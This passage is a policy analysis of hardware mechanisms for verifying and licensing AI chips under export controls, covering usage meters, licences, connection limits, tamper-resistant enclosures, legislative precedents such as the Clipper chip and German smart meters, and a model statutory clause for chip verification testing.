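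The invitations to the pilot could also test whether an independent security report on the mechanism makes operators abroad more willing to take part. Suppose the organisers invite 200 operators and send the report to half of them, chosen at random. If 60 per cent of that group agreed to take part, compared with 40 per cent of the others, the report probably made a difference. A gap of 5 percentage points could easily be chance. The organisers should also check a year later which chips both groups bought, since an operator may agree to a free trial and still place its next order with Huawei.

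## Assessing mechanisms that need new hardware

Four of the more ambitious proposals aren't ready for a field pilot because operators can't install them yet. They are signed usage meters, operating licences, limits on connecting chips, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which seal an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a processor that enforces agreed rules. Firmware could run weak versions of the first three, but strong versions would probably need new circuits. Evaluators can still identify the unproven component of each design and test it years before anyone manufactures the chip.

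### Usage meters

A usage meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy, or clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. James Petrie, a co-author, has argued for clock cycles, which are relatively easy to count and harder to falsify.

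A regulator can calculate an upper limit on the work a chip has done by multiplying the number of clock cycles by the most operations the chip can perform in one cycle. A chip running at 40 per cent of its peak would appear to have done 2.5 times as much work as it did, so an honest company could appear to cross a reporting threshold that it had not reached. Counting operations would be more accurate, but designers would have more counters to protect.

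The unproven component is a counter that the owner can't alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that current GPU counters are designed for debugging and that firmware can access them. The new counter must also keep its total when the owner cuts the power.

Even with a perfect meter, an owner could leave some chips out of the report or split a training run between several data centres, so a regulator would also need to know which chips had worked together.

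### Operating licences

A renewable licence would work roughly like this:

1. The licence provider writes a message containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an amount of work, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key held in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a forged licence fails.
3. The chip checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it used. The first check stops one licence from unlocking several chips, and the second stops an owner from using the same licence twice.
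4. A meter counts down the permitted work.
5. When the count reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, it falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

Extracting the key from the chip wouldn't defeat the licensing mechanism, because the key is public and can't sign licences. The owner would have to make the chip accept a false licence, miscount its work or ignore the result, perhaps by disturbing its voltage at the right moment. The unproven components are therefore the meter and the circuit that slows the chip. Commercial licences such as Intel On Demand don't show that either component would withstand an attack by a smuggler.

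Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Ansari puts the size of each block at under 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari considers that size too small once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5 per cent of the transistors, so space probably won't determine whether the design is practical. A prototype should show whether one dip in a shared power supply can defeat many blocks at once.

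Shorter licences would reduce how long a diverted chip keeps running, but would make lawful customers depend more on the provider. If licences last 30 days, a chip that someone diverts at a random moment will run for another 15 days on average. If expiry dates are evenly spread and nobody renews early, a three-day outage at the provider would stop a tenth of all chips with 30-day licences.

Renewals also have to be extremely reliable. If one in 10,000 fails, a cluster of 10,000 chips that renew every month has a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one chip each month, and a training job that needs every chip may stop with it. Cutting that chance to 1 per cent requires a failure rate of about one in a million. By the 3/*n* rule used for the border trial, testers would need 3 million renewals without a failure to demonstrate that rate. A thousand prototype boards renewing once a minute could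 complete them in 50 hours, but this would mostly reveal software faults and could easily miss a manufacturing defect that affects one board in 5,000.

### Limits on connecting chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a "fixed set", each chip exchanges data at full speed only with the chips in its own group. In an "adjustable cap", chips check each other's identities before communicating, and a regulator can change how many others each chip may connect to. Both designs depend on unproven ways of authenticating every fast link. The H100 has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's CPU, but according to the workshop report, the links between GPUs would probably need their own circuits. Nvidia had suggested that later chips would support encryption across several GPUs, so evaluators should check what current chips can do.

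The speed limit matters as much as the circuits that enforce it. When groups of chips train a model together, they exchange corrections to it, called gradients. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of gradients takes up about 140 gigabytes. According to Ansari, one proposal that grew out of a BIS request for comment would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group. Even at 1 gigabyte per second, sending the gradients would take about 140 seconds. If each training step took 10 seconds, the groups would spend most of their time waiting.

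But newer methods exchange gradients much less often. Developers trained one model, INTELLECT-1, with one exchange every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 140-second pause would lengthen training by about 6 per cent, and compressing the gradients would shorten the pause. Nobody yet knows whether these methods can produce models as good as the leading ones.

A much lower limit would be harder to get around. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest limiting groups of 128 chips to just enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. At an illustrative 1 megabyte per second, each exchange of gradients would take 39 hours. Loading a new model of the same size would take just as long, which could annoy a lawful customer. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing other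 large-scale computing.

An attacker may not need to defeat every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between groups. A smuggler with 10,000 chips in groups of 128 might have to open only 79 of them, one per group. At $10,000 per chip, that would cost $790,000, instead of $100 million for all 10,000. A high cost per chip therefore protects much less here than it does for a licence.

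Repairs also complicate the use of fixed sets of chips. At the 0.45 per cent annual replacement rate from the American supercomputing centre, more than four in ten groups of 128 chips would need at least one replacement each year. A fixed set therefore needs a secure way to admit new chips, which an attacker could try to exploit.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design that could combine all these functions. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything going in and out of the chip. This processor could sign a statement that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the exact total. It could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner or a group of governments. If it didn't receive a firmware update every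 three months or so, it would block the chip.

Sensors would detect any attempt to open the enclosure, and a separate circuit would then erase the secret keys. That circuit could also blow many tiny fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

The enclosure is the least proven component. Much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The sensors also have to work while the chip is unplugged in a shipping crate, which could be done with a backup battery. Alternatively, the key could be derived from the enclosure's physical properties, so that cutting the enclosure open destroys the key. Nobody has shown how much the guarantee processor would slow a large cluster by handling all its traffic.

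False triggers could be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose 10, worth $250,000 at Burga's figure of $25,000 each. These losses would add to about 45 ordinary replacements.

Ansari argues that when the adversary is a state, evidence of tampering is enough, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. But such evidence is useful only if someone inspects the chip, so a smuggled chip's enclosure has to protect the key by itself.

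### What testers can learn before the chip exists

| Method | A useful early test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Work through what happens if the power fails, a licence arrives twice or the provider's key leaks | Whether the finished circuits match the design |
| Simulation and network trials | Slow the links between groups of existing chips, then try to train a model across them | Whether an owner could remove the limit |
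| Formal proof | Prove that the work allowance never rises without a valid licence | Faults that an attacker causes by disturbing the circuits |
| Prototype boards | Run the meter and licence check on reconfigurable chips and disturb their voltage | Physical weaknesses of the final chip |
| Trial enclosures | Seal a GPU inside, ship it, run it for months and try to break in | Defects that appear only in mass production |

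The network trial is probably the best one to fund first, since it needs no new hardware and would supply the missing analysis of speed limits. A laboratory could test outside limits of 1 gigabyte, 10 megabytes and 1 megabyte per second. At each limit, one team would train a model using the best low-communication methods it could find, while another ran lawful work such as weather simulations and customer queries. If no limit slowed the training much more than the lawful work, there would be little point in designing the circuits.

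O'Gara and colleagues suggest reconfigurable chips, known as FPGAs, as a starting point if manufacturers won't cooperate. An FPGA can run the same logic as a planned security block, so testers can look for mistakes in that logic. But its physical layout differs from the final chip's, so a voltage attack that fails on the FPGA might succeed on the final chip.

Trials can expose a bad enclosure design quickly, but it takes a long time to confirm that a design is good. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 100 enclosures goes off by mistake each year, testers would need about 300 enclosure-years without a false trigger, for example 600 enclosures for six months. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 enclosure-years.

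### What readiness levels measure

NASA devised technology readiness levels to judge whether equipment was mature enough for a space mission. Assessors list the components a system depends on, collect the test results for each and compare them with the definition of each level. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. The least mature critical component usually sets the level for the whole system. Signature checks have worked in everyday products for years, which would put them at level 9. But if the tamper-resistant meter exists only as a design, the whole licensing system is at level 2 or 3.

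A "realistic environment" normally means realistic heat, vibration and workloads, and doesn't have to include anyone trying to break the system. Intel's SGX, a confidential-computing feature, was already in commercial processors when the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks defeated it, so by the usual definitions it was at or near the top of the scale. Researchers had broken it repeatedly before those attacks, as Ansari recounts.

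Ansari's ratings depend on the assumed attacker. He considers remote attestation "near-term" if it builds on existing commercial features, but thinks it still needs research if it must resist a state with physical access. An evaluator should therefore publish a readiness level only alongside the results of attacks on the prototype.

### Where the published assessments disagree

| Assessment | Method | Ratings | Timeline |
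|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop report (O'Gara and colleagues) | Expert discussion and literature | No scores; calls research on AI licensing "nascent" | Several years for major changes to chips |
| RAND report of 2024, as Ansari describes it | Analysis of existing chips and proposed designs | Some H100 features are reusable; security in an adversary's hands needs more research | None in Ansari's account |
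| Scher and Thiergart | Literature and discussions with experts | Bandwidth limits likely need only minor changes; one guarantee design is "especially promising" | Under two years to design and test that version, then time to fit it |
| Ansari | Literature | Meters, hardware-enforced licences and guarantees at levels 2–3; on-chip connection limits at level 1 | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread widely |

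The sharpest disagreement is over connection limits. Ansari gives on-chip limits his lowest rating, while Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits could work with small changes to existing technology. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who guards the limit. Scher and Thiergart assume that inspectors can enter the data centre and monitor the cables, so security doesn't depend only on the chip's resistance to tampering by its owner. Ansari also rates limits implemented on external equipment as near-term. A government that expects to have inspectors on site could reasonably use the more optimistic assessment, but one worried about smuggled chips should use Ansari's lower rating.

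The timelines for flexible guarantees are also for different products. The version that Scher and Thiergart expect within two years is a retrofit for existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant" of their idea is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also have a reason to be optimistic, because they are proposing the design.

Agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Gabriel Kulp led the RAND report and jointly led the workshop report. Petrie contributed to both the workshop report and the guarantee design. Ansari's development timeline comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Onni Aarne, also helped write the guarantee proposal. Ansari reviewed all this work but tested nothing himself, and where his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious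 view. His ratings reasonably summarize expert opinion in early 2026, but a prototype that survived a serious attack would be better evidence than all four assessments.

### Foster's proposal for operating licences

Foster plans a bill for next year that would make each advanced GPU verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America. In 2025 he described a similar plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He told Reuters then that the technology for tracking chips was readily available, and independent experts agreed. The availability of tracking technology doesn't show that a start-up lock would survive an attack by the chip's owner.

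The bill's wording will affect how well these mechanisms work. A check that applies only when a chip connects to the internet would not stop a smuggler from running it in an isolated data centre. A check only at start-up would let a diverted chip run until someone restarted it. Licences that expire after a set amount of work would close both gaps, but they need the meter, which is unproven.

Nvidia objects to the whole idea, and in August 2025 it called kill switches a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors (Taipei Times, 2025). The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but whoever controlled the licences would be an attractive target for attackers. The bill's supporters should have to show at least the following before Congress requires licences. The pass marks are suggestions.

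| Claim | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking diverted chips doesn't pay | An independent team attacks prototypes and then repeats the attack on new ones | Each additional chip costs more to unlock than a smuggler could earn from it |
| Lawful chips keep running | Millions of renewals, including during outages and repairs | Fewer than one wrongful stoppage per million renewals |
| One thief or official can't control every chip | Several organisations must sign each licence, and testers try to bypass them | No single organisation can issue a licence or block one |
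| The system can recover from a stolen key | Testers retire a key on prototype boards | Every board rejects the old key and accepts its replacement |

The last two need work at the design stage. If any three of five organisations could issue a licence together, a thief would need three keys. If each organisation were independently unavailable 1 per cent of the time, fewer than three would be available about 0.001 per cent of the time. But a chip that stores its public keys in unchangeable memory can't accept a new one after a theft. Designers would have to include spare keys from the start, and a secure way to retire compromised ones.

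Chip design cycles limit how soon a duty could apply. On Ansari's timeline, work that began in January 2027 would produce a usable mechanism between July 2028 and January 2031, and the mechanism would be widespread between July 2032 and January 2035. The earlier dates look optimistic for new circuits, since major design changes typically take two to three years and a serious flaw in the prototype could require another round of changes. If the deadline were the end of 2027, manufacturers would therefore have to use a firmware lock or stop exporting.

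A firmware lock might be a useful first step against resellers. Manufacturers could install it on new exports, correct mistakes with updates, and test it against the same attacks as a location check. It would do little about chips already abroad, whose owners could refuse the update. Hardware locks would also miss older chips, which smugglers could buy instead. If an AI chip stays in use for about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, unlocked chips sold just before a hardware requirement began would remain worth smuggling for some time.

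## Turning results into law: what earlier mandates show

A test result changes a legal duty only if the law gives it that effect. Suppose a red team fools a location check for $500 a chip, one month before the check is due to become mandatory. Depending on the law's wording, the duty might lapse, start late, switch to audits or take effect as planned. Legislators have faced this problem with other technologies, and anyone drafting a rule for chips can learn from their mistakes.

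### Four ways to connect a test to a duty

| Route | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Test first and legislate afterwards | Legislators can still change or drop the duty | Testing drags on while smuggling continues |
| Pass a duty that starts only on a technical finding | Companies can prepare, and an unready mechanism doesn't become mandatory | Officials may never make the finding, or may make it on thin evidence |
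| Make the mechanism a condition of certain export licences | A mistake affects few exporters, and BIS can correct it quickly | Smugglers buy chips that the condition doesn't cover |
| Mandate now and certify products later | Everyone knows the starting date | Certifiers check products against a requirement that may itself be flawed |

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act mixes the second and fourth routes, because it sets a date but ties the duty to the Secretary's recommendations.

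The licence route has a precedent in BIS's rules. Burga recounts that in 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The exemption was later copied into the rules for military exports, and the large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard. But smugglers want location checks to fail, unlike the cloud companies and their customers, who want the encryption to work.

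Burga's draft rule for chips tries to allow for this. A certified mechanism would have to be hard to circumvent, for example because the work grows with the number of chips. Exporters would have to report any evidence of successful tampering immediately, and BIS could revoke the certificate. Location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule is published, and features that limit a chip's usefulness for forbidden purposes could qualify after 10 months. The 10-month date looks far too early for anything that needs new circuits.

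Burga argues that a blanket mandate could force companies to install mechanisms that aren't commercially viable, though he accepts a mandate for well-understood methods such as delay-based location checks. He also points out that his scheme would do little harm if a certified mechanism failed, because the scheme wouldn't loosen export limits. That advantage would disappear if BIS used certification to relax the limits.

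### The Clipper chip: a sound review of one part

The Clipper chip had to stop strangers from listening to telephone calls but let the police listen if they had legal authority. In April 1993 the White House promised that outside experts would examine the chip's secret cipher, called Skipjack, and publish their findings. NIST invited 11 people, and six declined.

The other five met for three days in June and three in July. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years, or by finding a shortcut. They said a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on the National Security Agency's own design process and added some tests, which the agency's staff helped to run. One of the reviewers was also working on the AT&T telephone device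 that would contain the chip. The group put off assessing the whole system, including the police-access feature, until a later report because the government was still designing parts of it.

NIST proposed the chip's technology as a federal standard two days after the date of the interim report. Seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals objected that the government had not announced the details of the system, such as who would hold the keys. A member of NIST's advisory board called the notice "content-free". NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that independent experts had examined the algorithm, which was only one part of the system, and that procedures for protecting the keys were outside the scope of the rule.

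The flaw came to light two months after the approval. The National Security Agency had given Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, sample cards with a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls finding that a user could keep the strong encryption while making the police-access feature useless. The reviewers hadn't addressed whether the chip's own user could defeat that feature, so his finding didn't contradict them. An AI chip evaluation could leave the same gap if it tested the cryptography against outsiders but ignored attacks by the owner.

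NIST did not deny that the method worked. In a statement forwarded to a mailing list (Ferguson, 1994, *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*), the agency said the designers had known of the weakness and accepted it. It argued that the method was too slow for ordinary telephone calls and that anyone avoiding the police had simpler options, such as using a different device. This argument about deterrence is reasonable, and supporters of location checks make similar ones today. But it would have been more convincing in a published test report than in a reply to a front-page *New York Times* story.

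The Clipper chip is weaker evidence about mandates than opponents of the Chip Security Act suggest, because the standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies. Better testing probably wouldn't have saved the chip. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because the stored keys were an attractive target and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices, and some of those models had no Clipper chip, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

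### German smart meters: a trigger that failed in court

A 2016 German law required metering companies to install smart electricity meters. According to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, the duty took effect only once the federal cybersecurity agency (BSI) had confirmed that at least three independent manufacturers offered meters that met the legal requirements.

BSI did not make the finding until January 2020. Its *Allgemeinverfügung zur Feststellung der technischen Möglichkeit zum Einbau intelligenter Messsysteme* (2020) names three manufacturers whose gateways, the units that connect a meter to a communications network, had Common Criteria security certificates and approval from the national metrology institute. But the law also required interoperability, the ability to work with other companies' equipment, and for this BSI relied on the manufacturers' declarations. It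 ordered the finding to take effect immediately, without waiting for any lawsuits, because it judged that delay would cost the economy more.

BDEW (2019), the German energy industry's association, had warned two months earlier that the finding had to be legally sound because it would create rights and duties for many companies. In March 2021 a higher administrative court in Münster suspended the finding as probably unlawful. According to the court's press release, quoted in Wohnungswirtschaft heute (2021), nobody had certified the meters' interoperability as the law required, and nobody could have, because the meters did not meet the interoperability requirements. Companies could install other kinds of meter again for the time being.

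The repair took more than two years. According to VDE, an association of electrical engineers, BSI planned a formal certification process based on its own technical guidelines and promised to explain future findings more fully. The economics ministry also wanted to change the law, according to the consumer federation vzbv (2021). In May 2022, days before another court hearing, BSI withdrew the finding and, according to stadt+werk's *BSI kippt Markterklärung*, issued a substitute so that installation could continue. BBH's *Rollout of smart meters*, by the law firm that represented about 50 of the claimants, describes the withdrawal as a way to avoid a judgment.

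Parliament then removed the need for a finding by BSI and put a timetable with binding targets into the law itself, through a 2023 bill (Bundestag, *Drucksache 20/5549*). By the end of 2022, companies had fitted smart meters at only about 0.6 per cent of Germany's metering points, according to Ariadne (2024), a German energy research project. Ariadne describes many obstacles, so the court's decision explains only part of the delay.

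As with Clipper, the untested part caused the trouble. BSI had good evidence on security but only the manufacturers' word on interoperability. The equivalent for chips would be to attack the chip carefully in a laboratory but accept a manufacturer's assurance that its landmark servers are trustworthy. But the German dispute was about interoperability, so it offers no evidence about resistance to smugglers.

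Congress should not copy the three-manufacturer condition, which protected German buyers from depending on one supplier. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, and under this condition it would also be exempt from the duty if two smaller manufacturers failed to develop a mechanism. A separate finding for each chip model would avoid this problem.

The court in Münster corrected a weak finding, but an American court might not be able to. The U.S. House of Representatives text of June 2026 applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. The Secretary's report must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the text requires the Secretary to deliver it only to congressional committees. Outsiders may therefore have no right to see the evidence and little chance of challenging it in court,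 so a duty to publish would matter more in the United States than it did in Germany.

### Impaired-driving technology: a deadline that can move

In November 2021, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act ordered the US Transportation Department to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The system could monitor how someone drives or measure blood alcohol, but it had to do so passively, without asking the driver to blow into a tube. The department had three years to issue the rule, and manufacturers would then have two to three years to comply.

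The Act named no independent tester and set no error rate. It left the decision to the department, whose safety standards must by law be practicable and objective. The department's road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been researching alcohol sensors with car manufacturers since 2008, so it was judging a technology it had helped develop.

By the 15 November 2024 deadline, NHTSA had published only an advance notice asking for information, which comes before a proposed rule. Accuracy is one of the main difficulties. Americans make hundreds of millions of car journeys a day, so a detector that wrongly stopped a sober driver once in 1,000 would do so hundreds of thousands of times daily. NHTSA's later progress needs checking before anyone cites the case as a success or a failure.

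If the department decides that a standard can't yet meet the legal tests, the Act lets it extend the deadline to November 2027, but it must explain the delay to Congress every year. If there is still no standard ten years after enactment, it must send another report with the reasons and recommendations. The law therefore protects drivers from an unready technology, but delay automatically leads only to more reports, and no simpler requirement takes effect in the meantime.

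The comparison between cars and chips is closest for operating licences, because a wrongful shutdown could leave a lawful customer without working chips, much as a faulty detector could leave a driver stranded. It is weaker for location checks, where a false alarm normally leads only to questions. Congress can also fall back on physical audits for chips, an option with no obvious equivalent in road safety.

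### Australia's age checks: a test that could not stop the duty

Australia set a deadline for its social media age limit before it had finished testing age-checking technology. In late November 2024, its parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The duty took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government had already arranged a trial of the technology when the law passed, and the final report appeared about three months before the duty began.

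The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that also certifies age-checking products, ran the trial. It tested products from dozens of suppliers that had volunteered. The report concluded that companies could check ages privately, efficiently and effectively, though no single method suited every situation. Age estimates from faces were less reliable near the age limit, much as a location check is less reliable near a border.

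A negative report would not have stopped the duty from taking effect, because the law had no way to suspend it on technical grounds. The trial could still influence how platforms complied, and the regulator issued its guidance afterwards. The words "reasonable steps" reduced the risk, since a platform could combine several methods and replace one that worked badly.

The fixed date made platforms act quickly. In January 2026 the government announced that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. But that figure doesn't show how many children kept an account or opened another. BIS could make the same mistake by reporting how many chips had passed a location check without finding out how many diverted chips had also passed.

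A smuggling network with millions of dollars can evade checks much better than teenagers can, so a successful trial of age checks is weak evidence that location checks on chips would work.

### A model clause for chips

The cases support requiring some form of verification by a fixed date and using the test to choose which form. Congress would then avoid both an open-ended wait, as in Germany, and a test that can't affect the duty, as in Australia. The clause below uses the June text's timetable, and the periods are suggestions.

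1. **Tester.** NIST shall test every mechanism that the Secretary is considering requiring. It shall choose and pay an independent team to attack each one. Manufacturers shall supply samples, source code and design documents within 30 days of a request.
2. **Scope.** The tests shall cover the chip, its firmware, the landmark servers and the procedures for handling keys and alarms. They shall include attacks by the chip's owner. NIST shall list anything it did not test.
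3. **Pass marks.** Within 30 days of enactment, the Secretary shall publish the required detection rate, the limit on false alarms, the class of attacker and the minimum cost of circumvention per chip. The Secretary may not lower a pass mark after testing begins without publishing the reason.
4. **Finding.** By day 180, NIST shall report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time that each mechanism has passed, has failed or remains unproven. It shall publish the report by day 210, with instructions for any attack in a confidential annex.
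5. **Duty.** One year after enactment, exporters shall use a mechanism that has passed for the chip model and region concerned.
6. **Fallback.** Where no mechanism has passed, or NIST has made no finding, exporters shall arrange short-notice physical audits of randomly chosen chips. A mechanism that passes later may replace the audits.
7. **Extension.** The Secretary may postpone the duty in item 5 once, by up to 180 days, with published reasons. The fallback shall apply during the extension.
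8. **Retesting.** NIST shall repeat the relevant tests after a significant firmware change, a credible report of a new attack or the discovery of a diverted chip that had passed its checks.

With the "unproven" category in item 4, officials could have recorded that Clipper's cipher had passed and that its police-access feature was unproven, instead of treating the cipher's result as if it covered both. The law should treat an unproven mechanism as one that hasn't passed.

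Having the Secretary set the pass marks and NIST apply them would make it harder for either to adjust the standard to fit a disappointing result. The Secretary could still set low pass marks at the start, but publishing them would at least let critics object before the test.

The fallback also discourages stalling. If a missed deadline only delayed the duty, a manufacturer that disliked the law would have an incentive to send documents late. Under this clause, its customers would face audits instead. A manufacturer that preferred audits might still stall, so Congress would need to add a penalty for refusing to supply samples.

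Item 6 would also need an exception to the June text's "feasible and appropriate" limit so that a mechanism developed after enactment could replace the audits.

Audits on this scale would be expensive but possible. Checking 29 random servers at each of 500 sites would require 14,500 checks a year and would be enough to expose most large-scale use of replicas. At an hour per check, this would occupy about eight full-time auditors, plus travel and paperwork. If trials with hidden replicas showed that the audits often failed, the law should still require them as the best available check, but BIS should not rely on them to justify relaxing any export limits.

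This clause would be wrong for operating licences and connection limits. Items 5 to 7 assume that an audit can replace a weak mechanism without much harm, which isn't true once manufacturers have built a lock into millions of chips. For those mechanisms, Congress should order the tests and set a deadline for the report, then require a new vote before any duty takes effect.

### When to test again

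The June text sets fixed dates for its later assessments, but an attack could appear at any time, and some chips will still be in use after the last assessment. Retesting should therefore happen after events such as a new attack, as well as on fixed dates.

| Trigger | What to retest | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update that affects start-up, keys, signatures or replies to pings | The changed functions, and attacks that the old version resisted | 60 days after release |
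| New chip model, or a new way of loading keys | The whole mechanism | Before exporters rely on it |
| Credible report of a new attack | Whether it works on covered chips, and its cost per chip | 30 days for a first answer |
| Diverted chip that had recently passed its checks | The whole system, including servers and staff | 90 days |
| Two years without any other trigger | Known attacks, with current tools and prices | 90 days |

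Testing every firmware update in full would be impractical. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence had reached version 1.6 by August 2026, only three months after its general release. The manufacturer could instead send NIST the code for every update with a list of changes, and NIST could check a few "minor" updates at random to see whether the manufacturer had described them honestly. Urgent security fixes should reach customers immediately and be retested afterwards, so that the law doesn't keep chips vulnerable while they wait for approval.

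The last row matters because attacks become cheaper. An attack that needs a specialist laboratory today may need only rented equipment in two years, so a mechanism that passes now can later fail the same standard even if the chip hasn't changed.

A diverted chip that had passed its checks is the most useful trigger because it shows what real smugglers can do. BIS should send any such chip it recovers to the testers before returning or destroying it. A single case might be a clerical error, but the testers should rule out a copied key before concluding that.

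If a mechanism fails a retest, the manufacturer could have 90 days to fix it, with audits at the affected sites in the meantime. Exporters who relied on the earlier pass in good faith should not face penalties for it. Some owners will refuse the repaired firmware, a few of them because they are exploiting the flaw. After the 90 days, the landmark servers should therefore treat any chip still running the old version as unconfirmed, and BIS should add it to the list for a physical check.
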